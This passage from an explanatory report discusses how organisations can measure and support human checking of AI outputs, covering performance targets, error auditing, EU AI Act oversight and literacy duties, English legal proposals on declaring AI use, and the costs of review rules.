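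Colleagues who catch errors deserve credit in performance reviews, since this work otherwise goes unrecorded. Paying a bonus for each error caught seems riskier, because reviewers would have a reason to report trivial mistakes and colleagues might stop showing them early drafts.

**Scored forecasts.** Many teams repeatedly forecast sales or delivery dates. For each forecast, an employee can record her probability before and after consulting AI, and the firm can compare the two Brier scores once the outcomes are known. If the second score is no better, the AI isn't improving her forecasts, even if she feels surer of them. Few employees make enough such forecasts for a precise individual score, so the team's combined results are a better starting point.

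### Targets that work against the rules

If an organisation sets a target for how often staff use AI, an employee gets no credit for deciding that a question needs a phone call instead. A speed target is worse, because the easiest way to save time is to skip the checks. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief. One checks it against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. A manager who measures only time would reward the second analyst.

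Lijo cites a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants used AI on a task the researchers chose because the model handled it badly. They finished faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

Suppliers' claims can encourage unrealistic targets that leave no time for checking. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its test of professional tasks, it said that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. According to the GDPval paper, GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. Lijo calculates that review time would limit the gain to 3.6 times even if the model never failed.

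A better target would count errors as well as time. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. It is worth using only if an error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix. To count the errors, someone has to audit a sample of finished work, including some done without AI.

UNSW BusinessThink's *Building AI that knows what it doesn't know* argues that firms which judge outputs but ignore how people produced them will mistake AI's competence for their employees'. This is an opinion rather than a finding, but it fits the experiments in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy. Firms can still encourage AI use openly, without setting a quota.

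### What the law and professional bodies require

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Its *Article 14* requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of this tendency and to disregard, override or reverse the output. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

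The organisation that uses a high-risk system has duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Reviewers need authority and support because their doubts have little effect if they can't delay a decision.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include some systems for ranking job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. A consultancy that uses a chatbot to draft a market report would normally fall outside both groups.

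Article 4, on AI literacy, applies much more widely. It has been in force since 2 February 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The amended text, quoted in *AI literacy* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulator says they don't need certificates or standardised courses, but it recommends that they keep records of what they do.

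A firm could comply with Article 4 and still have staff who follow wrong answers, as the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did. Article 14 has a similar weakness, because someone can be aware of automation bias without being able to tell which answer is wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also points out that the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between suppliers and users.

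In England and Wales, proposals for lawyers rely more on personal responsibility than on disclosure. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) is an interim report on whether the courts need new rules. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, the council proposes that lawyers declare that they did not use AI to prepare witness statements for trial. Lawyers would not have to mention AI use in most other documents if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. Minor uses such as spell checking would need no declaration. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* expected the final report later in 2026.

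That approach makes sense for a court, which mainly needs to know whom to hold responsible. But a signature doesn't prove that anyone checked the document. A law firm has more reason than a court to ask about AI use, because its reviewers can still correct the document and need to know where to look for errors.

Professional bodies generally allow the use of AI but hold the professional responsible for checking its output. Law360's *Bar Council Flags AI Pitfalls After High Court Rebuke* reports that the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, sees "nothing inherently improper" in using reliable AI tools, provided that barristers understand them and ensure accuracy. The American Bar Association's ethics committee advised in 2024 that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. That year, the US Federation of State Medical Boards advised that doctors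 remain responsible for how they respond to AI recommendations.

These principles establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. They leave employers to provide time for checking and decide how much is enough.

### What the rules can cost

*Queue & AI* (2026) models an office in which every minute spent checking an AI draft also delays the work waiting behind it. The busier the reviewers are, the more doubtful a draft has to be before it is worth reviewing. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose each review adds a cost of 5 by delaying other work. Reviewing the 300 doubtful answers then costs 4,800 instead of 3,300, still well below 7,050. But the cutoff for review falls from 85% to 75%, so answers with an 80% chance of being right should go out unchecked.

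People may also use the rules to protect themselves. An employee who is blamed for errors but not for delay will send everything to review, including the 700 answers that aren't worth reviewing. She may also write "not established" about things she could have found in ten minutes. A manager can discourage this by asking what she looked for and by counting how often reviewers leave her answers unchanged.

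Organisations also risk relying on paperwork, because a form is easier to inspect than a judgement. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. Notes about checking could become just as meaningless if staff had to attach them to every email. It seems better to require notes only where an error would be serious and to repeat a few of the checks, because staff will soon write whatever is quickest if nobody ever tests their notes.

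The greatest harm from restricting AI may be that people never get good advice or refuse to follow it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians formed their own view first and then consulted the AI. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that banned the tool because of the 12 lower scores would also lose the 52 improvements. These counts don't show whether the tool does more good than harm, because one of the 12 could do more harm than several of the 52 do good, and the trial used written cases and didn't follow any patients. A hospital would need to assess how serious the harm is, as well as count the cases, before deciding how freely doctors should use the tool.
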